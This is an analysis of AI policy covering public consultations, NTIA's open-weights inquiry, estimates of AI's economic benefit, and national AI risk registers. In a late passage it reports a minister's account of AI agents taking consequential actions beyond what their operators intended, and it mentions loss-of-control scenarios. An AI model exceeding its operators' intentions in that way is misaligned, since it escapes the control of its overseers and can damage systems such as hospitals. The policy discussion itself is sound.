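| Legal responsibility for AI | A majority doubted that existing law would allocate it fairly | Accepted that its approach might not reach developers of the most capable models, and explored binding duties for them |
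| Using computing power to decide which models to regulate | Half thought it inadequate | Kept it as a possible first threshold, combined with tests of capability |
| A sandbox for AI products | Strong support, especially for one with several regulators | Funded a pilot advice service from four regulators |

The first row describes a real change of direction, but with no date for any law. In the third row, most respondents had wanted a sandbox, but the government offered advice instead. It also announced a central team to assess AI risks across government.

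The copyright consultation had a larger effect. Only 3% of respondents backed the government's proposal, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* (2026), and on 18 March 2026, nearly 13 months after the consultation closed, the technology secretary said the government "no longer has a preferred option". Mondaq's *UK government report on copyright and AI concludes more evidence is needed* quotes the official reasons: strong views in the consultation, gaps in the evidence and rapid change in the industry. It also quotes a critic who thinks ministers avoided taking a side. The gaps are a fair criticism of the process, because a ministry that announces its preferred option before gathering the evidence risks having to withdraw it.

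The Canadian government overstates what its consultation showed. ISED's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* calls the plan "exactly the pragmatic and prudent approach Canadians told us they wanted". But the roughly 11,300 respondents chose to take part, so they can't be taken to represent Canadians as a whole, and ISED's own summary describes them as divided.

### The NTIA inquiry, from question to conclusion

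In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to consult the public about powerful models with widely available weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) had to choose between restricting the release of weights, monitoring the risks and promoting openness. It received 332 comments and held two public events. It reported on 30 July 2024 and issued a fact sheet about the findings the same day (NTIA, 2024).

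Comments alone could not settle this, because one person could list the crimes that open-weight models make possible and another could reply that criminals already had search engines. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) therefore uses marginal risk, the risk a technology adds to what people could already do without it. A risk or benefit has to meet three conditions:

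1. It is greater with open weights than with closed ones.
2. It is greater than with other technologies, such as search engines, or with smaller AI models.
3. It comes from future models and goes beyond what models already released make possible. This condition matters mainly for restrictions, because nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded.

To illustrate the test with invented numbers, suppose fraudsters would steal $155 million a year if a new open-weight model were released. They would steal $100 million of that with email and search engines alone. Closed models add $30 million, open-weight models already in circulation add $20 million, and the new model adds the last $5 million. Banning the new model would therefore prevent at most $5 million of the $155 million in losses.

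The test stops a government from blaming open weights for harm that would happen anyway. Its flaw is that each release raises the baseline for the next. Ten models that each add $5 million in harm will together add $50 million, although none looks dangerous on its own. NTIA warned that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to release another, but its three conditions set no limit on the total added harm.

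The inquiry's scope was also a problem. Biden's order covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters, and NTIA left out those with fewer than 10 billion. Yet NTIA acknowledged that people use open-weight models well below that size to make sexual images of children, and of adults without their consent. The inquiry therefore left out most of the models behind one of the clearest existing harms from open weights. Size was also a poor guide to ability. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, beat the older Llama 2 70B on several tests.

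NTIA concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting the release of model weights now or ruling out restrictions later. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance and act when a risk crosses one. It argued that restrictions would hinder safety research, push investment abroad and achieve little if other countries kept releasing weights. The main objection is that evidence of danger may appear only after a release, which nobody can reverse. NTIA's answer was to monitor closed models for early warning. It used the term "policymaking runway" for the time between a new ability appearing in a leading closed model and the same ability appearing in an open one.

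An appendix shows how a threshold might work for weapons. One axis of a grid is how much training a person needs to build a weapon with a model's help, from none to a doctorate, and the other is how hard the materials are to buy. If somebody with a master's degree could build one with unregulated materials from a specialist supplier, officials should consider restricting either the models or the materials. Restricting models is an option in 11 of the 16 boxes. NTIA offered the grid only as an illustration and admitted that the government could not yet monitor or respond effectively to many of the risks.

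Later events support the decision not to restrict open-weight models more strongly than they support the plan to monitor them. An American ban would not have stopped DeepSeek from releasing its models in China. President Trump revoked the order behind the inquiry in January 2025, and his AI Action Plan encouraged open-weight models. The US did keep some capacity to monitor them, as CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek showed.

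But governments now have very little time to act before open models catch up with closed ones. NTIA expected this to take "months or years", and by 2026 the Government Office for Science put the gap at about three months. The inquiry took nine months from the president's order to the report. A government that begins a similar inquiry when a closed model first shows a dangerous ability will probably finish long after open models have it too.

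The evidence has also changed. In 2024 NTIA found that no current model gave more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. But GO-Science has since claimed, citing Anthropic, that AI crossed critical thresholds in 2025. By NTIA's reasoning, warning signs like this in closed models should prompt a decision about open ones. That decision requires agreed thresholds, and NTIA's report contained only a template for them.

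### What citizens' panels add

A panel of randomly chosen citizens can include people who might not answer a call for evidence. Organisers typically write to thousands of random addresses, then draw lots among the volunteers so that the group matches the population by age, sex, region and education. Members hear from experts, question them and agree recommendations over several days. People can still refuse the invitation, so the method reduces self-selection but does not eliminate it.

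The People's Panel on AI is an example of public deliberation. Connected by Data, a campaign group and not the government, organised the panel, which met over four days of the AI Fringe, a series of events held alongside the 2023 Bletchley summit. The organisers called the 11 members "representative" and drew them from across the country, but did not explain in their published account whether they used a lottery. A group of 11 is too small to represent a population statistically, however its members are chosen.

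Members tried AI tools, questioned specialists and made seven recommendations. One was for the AI equivalent of an aircraft's black box, a record that would protect companies' intellectual property but which investigators could open when something goes wrong. A facilitator reported that several members ended the week less afraid of AI and more confident about challenging its misuse. An open call can't show such a change because it collects opinions only once, without first giving people a chance to learn.

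The panel also named things AI should never do, such as replace human contact where human contact is better. Engineers have no special authority on what AI should never do, and companies that sell AI systems have an interest in the answer. A ministry that wants this kind of judgement should put a real choice to its panel, such as whether a hospital may use an AI receptionist if it shortens waiting times by a third. It should also promise beforehand to answer each recommendation in writing.

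## Estimating the economic opportunity

A bank can measure how many hours AI has saved its call centre, but nobody can yet observe AI's benefit to the whole economy. Economists instead calculate it from estimates of which tasks AI can help with, how many firms will use it and how much they will save, and errors in these estimates multiply. The UK government has used figures of both £400 billion and £120 billion for 2030.

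### From tasks to the whole economy

The calculation starts with task exposure, the share of work tasks that a model could speed up considerably. Researchers take a database of the tasks in each occupation and judge whether a language model would help with each one. Suppose a legal secretary spends 10 hours of a 40-hour week drafting letters, 6 hours summarising files and 24 hours with clients and paper records. If a model can speed up the drafting and summarising, 40% of the job is exposed. Averaging over all the jobs in an industry gives the industry's exposure. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) estimates exposure at 50% to 80% in services such as finance and software, and at about 10% to 30% in farming, mining and construction.

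An exposed task saves nothing until somebody uses AI for it, so the formula has three parts:

productivity gain = share of tasks affected × rate of adoption × average cost saving

Published values for these inputs vary widely. In the International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom*, Bellon, Deb and colleagues (2026) cite studies in which AI could help with 23% to 80% of tasks and raise productivity on them by 15% to 55%. Filippucci and colleagues at the OECD expect between 30% and about 60% of British firms to use AI in their core business by 2034.

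| Input | Low | High | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks affected | 23% | 80% | 3.5 |
| Rate of adoption | 30% | 60% | 2.0 |
| Saving on each task | 15% | 55% | 3.7 |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 1.0% | 26.4% | 25.5 |

The saving on each task contributes most to the spread of estimates, closely followed by the share of tasks. Varying these two inputs alone nearly reproduces the range in the literature, which Bellon and colleagues put at below 1% to 35% over a decade. The OECD economists emphasise the speed of adoption instead, but they fix the saving at 30% in their main scenarios, so the saving cannot add to the spread of those results.

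The high case also makes the common mistake of confusing extra output with time saved. Someone who gets 55% more done in an hour needs only 35% less time for the same work, because 1 − 1/1.55 is 0.35. With a 35% saving, the high case becomes a 17% cut in working time, or about 20% more output per hour rather than 26%.

Adding up the gains of separate industries can overstate the total. Suppose productivity doubles in a quarter of the economy and stays the same in the rest. A simple weighted sum gives a gain of 25%. But if people want software and legal advice only in fixed proportion to food, housing and care, workers move from the improved industries to the others, and total output rises by only about 14%. Economists call this Baumol's growth disease. *Miracle or Myth*, a slide presentation by Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2025), gives an American example. From 1995 to 2007, the productivity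 of computer and electronics makers rose by around 800%, while their share of the economy fell from 2.2% to 1.7%.

### Why Acemoglu and the OECD disagree

The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), he calculates that AI will raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. Total factor productivity is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and equipment. Filippucci and colleagues estimate that AI will add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points *a year* to labour productivity, or output per hour worked, in countries such as the United States and the United Kingdom.

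Labour productivity usually rises faster than total factor productivity, because firms that become more productive also buy more equipment. In *Miracle or Myth*, an earlier estimate for the United States, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024) converted 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points of total factor productivity growth into 0.4 to 0.9 points of labour productivity growth, roughly one and a half times as much. The same conversion applied to Acemoglu's figure gives 0.1 points a year.

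| Input | Acemoglu | OECD, slow adoption | OECD, fast adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks affected | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Rate of adoption | 23% | 30% | 60% |
| Average cost saving | 14.4% | 30% | 30% |
| Total factor productivity after ten years | +0.66% | +2.7% | +9% |
| Labour productivity growth, points a year | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.3 |

The OECD economists calculate exposure separately for each industry, so the 30% and 50% are round numbers that fit those estimates and reproduce their published range.

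Each input at least doubles between Acemoglu's estimate and the OECD's fast scenario, so no single assumption explains the gap. On exposure, Acemoglu counts tasks that a language model could help with directly, while the OECD's faster scenarios add tasks that need extra software around the model. On adoption, Acemoglu assumes that AI will be worth paying for in only 23% of exposed tasks within ten years, a share he took from a study of computer vision. The OECD economists instead assume that AI will spread like electricity in the slow scenario, like computers and the internet in the medium one, and like mobile phones in the fast one.

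The two estimates of savings draw on similar experiments and differ mostly in which costs they apply the savings to. Acemoglu starts with a 27% saving in labour costs and roughly halves it, because wages are only about half the cost of a task. Filippucci and colleagues apply a 30% saving to all costs, reasoning that a worker who finishes sooner also frees up a computer and a desk.

Both sides measured exposure using the language models of 2023, which could not do the long software tasks that agents completed in 2026. Acemoglu's exposure figure therefore looks too low, and even the OECD's top figure could be exceeded. Bellon and colleagues add that AI could speed up innovation, which the formula leaves out. Acemoglu's caution about savings has held up better. He warned that early experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn, and that results on harder tasks may be weaker. *AI Economics*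 (2026), a personal blog, reports that Anthropic estimated a gain of 1.8 points a year from the tasks people use Claude for, then cut it to between 0.7 and 1.2 after allowing for failures and new bottlenecks.

Labour productivity in the G7 grew by an average of 0.6% a year from 2014 to 2023, according to the OECD (quoted in Conversable Economist's *AI and Future Growth*, 2026). Even the OECD's lower figure, an extra 0.4 percentage points a year, would raise that rate by two-thirds, and an extra 1.3 points would roughly triple it.

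### Checking a committee's £400 billion

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, a House of Commons report on AI safety from November 2026, opens with a paragraph headed "The prize". The committee quotes the OECD range of 0.4 to 1.3 points and equates it with "up to £38 billion" of extra output each year and an economy "up to £400 billion larger after ten years". It used current UK output as the base for these figures.

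If £38 billion is 1.3% of output, total output is about £2.92 trillion. Growth of 1.3% a year for ten years compounds to 13.8%, or £403 billion. At the bottom of the range, growth of 0.4% a year would add about £12 billion in the first year and 4.1%, or about £120 billion, after ten. Both of the committee's figures therefore come from the top of the range. The words "up to" make them accurate, but readers are given the whole range only in percentage points, with just the most favourable end converted into pounds.

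The gain "each year" is cumulative, so the economy would be £38 billion larger after one year, about £76 billion larger after two, and so on.

The top figure may also apply to the United States rather than the United Kingdom, because the OECD economists' range of 0.4 to 1.3 points covers both countries. The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026), which the committee cites in the same footnote as the OECD paper, gives 0.4 to 1.2 for the UK alone. With 1.2 points, the ten-year figure falls to £370 billion. Filippucci and colleagues also had to estimate the UK's current adoption rate from its digital infrastructure, skills and mix of industries, because they could not find UK survey data comparable with most other countries'.

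The committee also treated growth in labour productivity as growth in output. Output equals hours worked multiplied by output per hour, so the two grow at the same rate only if total hours stay the same. If output per hour rises by 13.8% over ten years while hours fall by 5%, output rises by 8.1%, and the £403 billion falls to about £237 billion. Hours might fall because workers lose their jobs and cannot find others, or because people choose shorter weeks, which would be a benefit that output figures don't include.

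A different £400 billion figure was already in circulation. The government's AI Opportunities Action Plan had claimed that AI could add that much by 2030. In a written answer of 26 October 2026 (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), the AI minister Kanishka Narayan said the claim came from a 2023 report that Google had commissioned from the research company Public First. Stan (2026), in *UK AI growth figure of £400bn came from a Google report*, covered the answer 12 days before the committee's report came out. A third £400 billion figure appears in *The UK's £1 trillion AI opportunity methodology*, by the consultancy BCG.

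| Who | What the £400 billion measures | Growth behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Public First, for Google | Value that generative AI tools could create for the economy by 2030 | Not stated as a yearly rate |
| The Commons committee | Extra output in a single year, ten years from now | 1.3 points a year |
| BCG | Extra output added up over a whole decade | 0.3 points a year |

On the committee's measure, BCG's 0.3 points would make the economy only about £90 billion larger after ten years. Three matching headline figures can therefore seem to confirm one another independently, even though they describe quite different futures. Wording can vary even within one company. Narayan described the 2023 estimate as "over £400 billion", while Public First's *Unlocking the £200 Billion AI Opportunity*, which announced a later report with Google, gives "up to £400 billion".

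The government's own estimate is now £55 billion to £140 billion of gross value added, a measure close to GDP, in 2030. Narayan gave £120 billion as the central figure and called the estimates "hugely uncertain". Ministers had linked this range to the OECD's 0.4 to 1.3 points in November 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The two ranges are not proportional, since 1.3 points would be worth about £179 billion if 0.4 points were worth £55 billion. Perhaps the government assumed that even fast adoption starts slowly, so much of the benefit arrives after 2030, but neither Narayan's answer nor the November one explains the calculation.

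### The January 2026 labour market assessment

The UK government's assessment, published on 28 January 2026, asked how AI capabilities were developing and what they might do to British jobs. Officials collected no new data. They reviewed experiments, business surveys, job advertisements and international estimates, and reached five judgements:

1. AI is improving rapidly in coding, cyber security and research, but may not improve as fast elsewhere.
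2. Britain's large service sector puts it in a good position to gain, and also exposes many workers.
3. AI speeds up particular kinds of work, but nobody knows when this will show in the results of whole firms or the economy.
4. Hiring has fallen faster in exposed occupations, though AI may not be the cause.
5. The evidence leaves many of the most important policy questions open.

The assessment helps test the formula's inputs. It puts about 70% of British workers in exposed occupations, compared with 60% in the United States. This IMF figure counts people whose jobs contain some tasks that AI could perform or improve, so a person can be counted as exposed even if most of their tasks are not. Using 70% as the share of tasks in the formula would therefore inflate the result. About half of these exposed workers are in jobs that AI is more likely to support than replace, for example because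 the jobs involve personal responsibility or because mistakes have serious consequences.

Adoption is harder to establish. The government found that around one in five firms used AI or planned to, and that fewer than a third of employees in adopting firms used it. Bellon and colleagues put British business adoption at 34% in mid-2025, using surveys with different questions and a different mix of firms. The choice between these two adoption rates alone changes the estimated gain by a factor of 1.7.

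Evidence on savings has a similar weakness. The experiments show gains from 20% in some kinds of IT support to 59% in writing, but researchers tend to choose clearly defined tasks. Of the firms using AI, 56% reported higher productivity, mostly by up to 20%, but these were their own assessments. The government found little solid statistical evidence that firms that use more AI are more productive overall. The AI Security Institute's *AI and the future of work* describes a pilot study, run alongside the government's new Future of Work Unit, that partly addresses this weakness. It measured gains on common tasks with a sample meant to represent the British workforce.

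Officials hesitated to blame AI for the fall in hiring because other causes could also explain it. Between 2022 and 2025, job advertisements fell by 38% in occupations highly exposed to AI and by 21% in less exposed ones. The number of people aged 16 to 24 working in computer programming fell by 44% in one year. However, central banks had begun raising interest rates before ChatGPT appeared, and higher rates especially hurt finance, technology and professional services, which are also the industries most exposed to AI. Hospitality, which is much less exposed, accounted for 53% of British job losses between October 2024 and August 2025.

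Officials were right not to turn this into a forecast of lost jobs, but their decision left the government with an official estimate of AI's contribution to output and no estimate of its effect on employment. According to PoliticsHome, the employment minister, Diana Johnson, confirmed in a written answer that the Department for Work and Pensions had made no current assessment of that effect, though the government was planning for several possible outcomes.

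### A plan confined to opportunities

The AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 focuses on the opportunities of AI rather than the risks. Keir Starmer's government commissioned it within days of winning the July 2024 election from Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who had worked on the Vallance review, and did not ask him to estimate the harm that faster adoption might cause. Clifford made 50 recommendations about computing power, data, skills, regulation, public services and support for British AI companies. Some concern safety, such as one to keep funding the AI Security Institute, but they appear under a heading about enabling AI development and adoption.

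The UK government's formal response, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), came out on the same day as Clifford's recommendations. It gives a verdict and a timetable for each one, and most verdicts are "agree". As with the response to Vallance, the wording of the commitments is more informative than the verdicts. Clifford wanted a long-term infrastructure plan backed by a ten-year investment commitment, but the government agreed to publish a ten-year "roadmap". He wanted at least five valuable public data sets identified quickly, but the government agreed to "explore" how to do it. It agreed only partially to a copyright-cleared collection of British media for training AI. It gave no verdict on text and data mining and pointed to its copyright consultation.

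A year later, the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), a progress report, announced that the government had met its commitments on 38 of the 50 actions (76%). However, a commitment to explore something is much easier to meet than a commitment to build it, and the count gives a supercomputer the same weight as a set of guidelines. In April 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the government had "progressed" 38 of the recommendations, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This is a weaker claim than saying that the government had met its commitments.

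Neither count shows how much the plan has added to the economy. To estimate that, the government would have to compare, say, firms that received help to adopt AI with similar firms that did not. This comparison would be easiest to plan before the help begins.

### Why benefits and risks rarely share a unit

Economists can add up the gains of a law firm and a software company in pounds because extra output has a market price, but many harms have no such price. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) describes sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, biased profiling of prisoners, and face recognition in public without consent. Estimates of legal costs or lost earnings would leave out most of what is wrong with such treatment. The business committee's report gives the benefits in billions of pounds under "The prize" but describes the risks in words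 under "The peril" in the same chapter.

Some risks can be measured in the same unit as the gains, and reviews could make more use of this. Bellon and colleagues used one economic model to estimate both what better skills and lighter regulation would add to British output and what Britain would lose if it were cut off from foreign AI models. They found that even moderate disruptions could cause large losses. *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) discusses market concentration and price-fixing by algorithms alongside the expected gains.

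When separate teams write the documents on benefits and risks, they can also assume different rates of adoption. An economist who expects AI to spread as fast as mobile phones did will estimate a large gain. That speed would give workers less time to retrain and regulators less time to find faults, but the risk team may have assumed slower adoption. A reader who compares the two results is then weighing the benefits of rapid adoption against the dangers of gradual adoption. The two teams should use the same adoption scenarios, even if one reports in pounds and the other in numbers of people harmed.

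The separation also makes it hard to judge a safeguard. Suppose a safety check delays all of AI's economic gains by one month and cuts the chance of a £1 trillion disaster by two percentage points. Over ten years, the delay costs the country about one month of the tenth year's gain, which is £34 billion at the top of the committee's range and £10 billion at the bottom. The reduction in risk is worth £20 billion on average. The check is therefore worth having at the bottom of the range but not at the top, so a minister who had seen only the "up to" figures would turn it down.

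## Assessing risk across government departments

A minister can judge whether a safety check is worth its cost only if somebody has estimated how likely a disaster is and how much harm it would do. No single ministry can make these estimates for all of AI. A health department knows what a faulty diagnosis tool could do to patients, a finance ministry tracks bank fraud, and an energy department knows which power stations still have manual controls. Governments combine this knowledge through cross-department assessments. Australia's cross-government review of 2026 had to do the same.

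### From many departments to one register

Departments usually start by filling in a standard form that describes a risk, its possible causes, its likelihood, the harm it would do, the evidence for these estimates and any existing safeguards. All departments score their risks on a common scale, so that "high" means the same thing everywhere. A central team then questions odd scores, merges duplicates and enters the results in a register that names an owner for each risk.

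A common scale is hard to achieve. The UK government, for example, has two five-point likelihood scales relevant to AI. One is in the National Risk Register, the public list of the most serious emergencies the country might face. The other is in the *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), which is for teams that build, buy or run AI systems in public bodies.

| Score | National Risk Register | AI Risk Management Toolkit |
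|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Below 5% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 5–20% |
| 3 | 1–5% | 20–50% |
| 4 | 5–25% | 50–80% |
| 5 | Above 25% | Above 80% |

An event with a 30% chance scores 5 on the first scale and 3 on the second. Each scale suits its purpose, because national emergencies are rarer than software faults. But the Government Digital Service encourages departments to share their logs of AI risks with the government's central AI risk team, which will have to convert the scores to compare them with national ones.

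The toolkit's likelihood table does not give a time period, which causes a similar problem. The National Risk Register uses five years for accidents and natural hazards and two years for attacks, because attackers change their methods quickly. A risk with a 2% chance of occurring each year has a 9.6% chance over five years but only 4% over two, so it scores 4 as an accident and 3 as an attack.

### Level of risk

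The level of risk combines an event's likelihood with its harm, most simply by multiplying the two to get an expected loss. Suppose a central team receives two forms. One is for the failure of an AI system that pays benefits, which has a 2% chance of happening each year and would cause £500 million of harm. The other is for a wave of AI-written scams, which has a 20% chance each year and would cause £20 million of harm.

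- **Payment failure:** 0.02 × £500 million = £10 million a year
- **Scams:** 0.20 × £20 million = £4 million a year

If the forms had no box for likelihood, the minister would see only a £500 million loss from a payment failure and a £20 million loss from scams, so the payment failure would look 25 times as serious instead of two and a half times. That order is right in this case, but if the yearly chance of a payment failure were 0.5%, its expected loss would be £2.5 million and the scams should come first. The minister also could not tell whether a remedy was worth its cost. A backup system that costs £3 million a year and halves the chance of failure saves £5 million a year if that chance is 2%, but only £1.25 million if it is 0.5%.

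Multiplying scores is a poor substitute for multiplying the underlying figures. On the toolkit's scales, any financial loss above £1 million gets the top impact score of 5, so both harms get a 5. The payment failure then scores 1 × 5 = 5 and the scams at least 2 × 5 = 10, which reverses the order given by the underlying figures. A central team ranking risks for the whole government should notice this, though a team running one small project may never do so.

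An expected loss can also obscure the size of a rare, catastrophic loss. A payment failure with a 1 in 50 chance each year of costing £500 million has an expected loss of £10 million a year, but the actual loss in any year is either nothing or £500 million. A department that sets aside £10 million a year will be badly short if the failure comes early.

The danger is greater when departments share a supplier. Suppose ten departments each report a 2% yearly chance of losing £50 million because an AI model fails. The total expected loss is £10 million a year. If the failures are independent, there is almost no chance that all ten happen in the same year. If all ten departments rely on the same model, there may be a 2% chance of losing £500 million at once, which nobody could see from one department's form. A central team should therefore ask which systems departments have in common, and record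 likelihood and harm in separate columns beside the expected loss.

Averages can mislead in published registers too. For the 2023 National Risk Register, the Cabinet Office grouped some sensitive risks and plotted each group at the average of its members' scores, according to its *Risk assessment methodology*. A group with three risks that score 2 for impact and one that scores 5 would appear at 2.75, below "moderate", although it includes a catastrophic risk. The Cabinet Office had a good reason to protect security details, but it could probably still have published each group's highest score.

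### The American sector assessments

The United States has carried out the best-documented cross-department assessment. In the October 2023 order that also led to the NTIA inquiry, President Biden gave nine federal agencies 90 days to assess the risks of AI in critical infrastructure, such as water, power, banking and hospitals, and required them to repeat the assessment every year. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) supplied a template through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and the agencies submitted 17 assessments, covering 16 sectors and one subsector.

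In *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2024), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, checked all 17 risk assessments against six activities it drew from federal guidance.

| Activity | Assessments that did it fully | What the others lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 of 17 | Two were incomplete |
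| Identify uses of AI | 17 of 17 | Nothing |
| Identify risks, including threats, vulnerabilities, likelihood and impact | None | 16 did part of this, but only one assessment gave likelihoods |
| Measure the level of risk | None | No measure reflected both likelihood and harm |
| Identify remedies | 16 of 17 | One did not address this |
| Match remedies to risks | None | Seven did part of this and ten did none |

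The agencies were much better at describing AI than at assessing its risks. DHS counted more than 150 beneficial uses in the assessments, an average of about nine in each. One agency described the risks of using AI to run communications networks and wrote that there were multiple strategies for keeping the networks reliable, but it didn't name any. GAO thought the agencies matched remedies to risks poorly partly because their assessments left out levels of risk. An agency that does not know which of its risks are largest has little basis for deciding where to put its strongest safeguards.

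The agencies blamed the 90-day deadline, and most also cited the rapid change in AI and the lack of data about its uses and risks. GAO also blamed the template, in which DHS had not asked for likelihoods, levels of risk or how remedies matched risks.

The results suggest that the template mattered most. Nearly every agency completed the parts it covered, but none fully completed the three activities it left out. If lack of time had been the main problem, the gaps would probably have varied more between agencies. The deadline may still have made the template worse. GAO dates the template to November 2023 in one place and December in another. If December is right, at least a third of the 90 days had passed before agencies knew what to fill in.

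GAO checked whether each element was present but not how well it was done, so an agency could have passed the test for likelihood by giving every risk the same arbitrary probability. GAO also withheld the names of the sectors because the material was sensitive, so other agencies and outside experts cannot use its report to identify and learn from the one assessment that gave likelihoods.

### What DHS changed

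CISA issued a new template in August 2024, during GAO's audit. It required agencies to define specific threats, vulnerabilities and consequences, link remedies to particular uses of AI, and express some parts of the risk as percentages or rankings. GAO found that the template still did not fully cover likelihood or the level of risk. A framework that DHS published in November 2024 covered the impact of AI failures but, according to CISA officials, not their likelihood.

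DHS agreed with GAO's recommendation to fill these gaps and promised further guidance by 31 March 2025, even though the second round of assessments was due at the end of January. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, ending its requirement for a yearly AI assessment. The agencies still have a general duty under a 2021 law to assess risks to their sectors.

In February 2026, GAO still listed the recommendation as open on its audit page. DHS had postponed completion to 31 March 2027, two years later than it first promised, because the administration had paused a separate memorandum on infrastructure security during a wider policy review. GAO does not report on that page that agencies completed a second round of assessments, so the January 2024 round, in which the assessments were incomplete, may be the only one they have finished.

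The episode shows that a yearly assessment is fragile when it depends on a presidential order. The first round of any assessment is likely to have gaps, and most of the assessment's value comes from correcting them in the second. A legislature can protect the second round by requiring assessments by law, but if the law also specifies the template, the template would be hard to update as AI changes.

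### The UK's central AI risk team

The British government proposed a central team in its March 2023 white paper on AI regulation, and the science ministry, DSIT, set one up that autumn. The team, called the Central AI Risk Function, includes specialists in risk, regulation, data science, engineering, economics and law. It keeps a register of individual AI risks, with the likelihood and impact of each, and identifies who in government should be responsible for each one. DSIT handles remedies that involve several departments.

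In principle, this arrangement avoids the main American mistake because the register has a place to record likelihood, but outsiders cannot tell how well officials fill it in. In February 2024 DSIT described the planned register as a "single source of truth" for regulators, departments and external groups, and promised a targeted consultation on it that year. The same month, the minister Saqib Bhatti told the UK Parliament that the government had committed to publishing the register and would begin a call for evidence in the spring. An MP asked how many risks the register contained, but the answer, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, gave no number.

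The commitment weakened after the government changed in July 2024. That December, Patrick Vallance, by then a minister, told the UK Parliament only that the government was "considering how best to engage the wider public" on AI risks. Ministers have since described the register's contents in general terms. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, told Parliament in February 2026 that the register includes loss-of-control scenarios, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system.

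There is good reason to keep some entries secret, because a list of the country's weak points would help attackers. But external groups need to be able to read the entries to use them as a "source of truth". One compromise would be to release a public version of the internal assessment, as the government does with the National Risk Register. DSIT could publish the less sensitive entries in full, with their likelihoods and confidence ratings, and give only the number and general type of the others.

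### AI in the national risk registers

AI first appeared in the National Risk Register in 2023, according to Tech Monitor. The Cabinet Office based that edition on an internal assessment completed in 2022. The register treated AI as a chronic risk, meaning a continuing problem that gradually weakens the economy, security or way of life. Acute risks are separate events that need an emergency response, such as a flood or a terrorist attack.

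Officials assess an acute risk by its reasonable worst case, which is the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely variations. For a pandemic, *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK government, 2026) uses a scenario in which up to half the population falls ill. It gives this scenario a 5–25% chance of occurring within five years and the highest impact score. The estimate applies only to that scenario, so a milder pandemic could be considerably more likely.

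The department responsible for a risk scores it, using data and models for accidents and natural hazards. For attacks, officials weigh the attackers' intent and abilities and the weakness of their targets, then express the result using the probability yardstick. Experts from industry, universities and charities challenge the scores. In the 2023 edition, a line through each plotted point showed how uncertain its scores were.

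A reasonable worst case tells hospitals and power companies what to prepare for. But officials should not multiply its likelihood by its harm and treat the result as the total expected loss. Suppose an AI payment system has three ways to fail in a given year:

| Failure | Yearly chance | Harm | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 20% | £20 million | £4 million |
| Reasonable worst case | 2% | £500 million | £10 million |
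| Extreme | 0.1% | £20 billion | £20 million |

The reasonable worst case accounts for £10 million of a £34 million total, and the extreme failure that officials discounted accounts for more than half. Discounting extreme failures matters particularly for AI, because much of the concern about advanced systems involves unlikely disasters. It is also harder to decide what is "reasonable" for AI agents than for floods, which have a long record. A central team can at least give all departments the same cut-off, such as a yearly chance of 0.1%, and keep a separate list of less likely cases.

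The 2026 edition, published in July, contains 95 risks and scenarios. It adds entries for attacks on data infrastructure and for "digital resilience failure", partly because of the worldwide IT outage of July 2024. The guide still classes AI as a chronic risk, but owners of acute risks must now show how AI and other chronic risks could make their risks worse.

The UK government's separate *Chronic Risks Analysis*, released in July 2025, discusses 26 chronic risks over the medium to long term. The Cabinet Office and GO-Science considered traditional probabilistic assessment less effective for long-running problems, so they developed a method that relies on published evidence, workshops and scenarios. The AI chapter covers bias, fraud, job losses, cyberattacks and other harms, but gives no score for likelihood or impact. A diagram links AI to five other chronic risks and two acute ones: cyberattacks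 and attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Treating AI as a chronic risk works well for changes that have no clear starting date, such as growing dependence on a few AI companies, but less well for sudden accidents. In a statement to Parliament, *Artificial intelligence update*, the AI minister Narayan (2026) described incidents that summer in which AI agents took consequential actions beyond what their operators had intended. OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute had all reported cases. An agent that damages a hospital's computers in one afternoon would fit the government's definition of an acute risk much better than that of a chronic one.

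The government would presumably answer that the register prepares the country for consequences, whatever their cause. A hospital that loses power needs a generator whether a storm or an AI agent caused the outage. This is a good argument about responding to outages, but preventing the two kinds takes very different measures. Somebody has to decide who may switch off an agent that is running in several departments, and how quickly. An acute entry for AI accidents, with a named owner, would make that decision harder to postpone.

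The documents also need frequent updates. Narayan cited AI Security Institute tests in which the length of cyber tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. If that rate continued, the length would grow about 28-fold in two years, the period that a likelihood score for an attack covers. The government plans a new chronic risks analysis before the end of the current Parliament, which could be as late as 2029.

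### When the likelihoods are guesses

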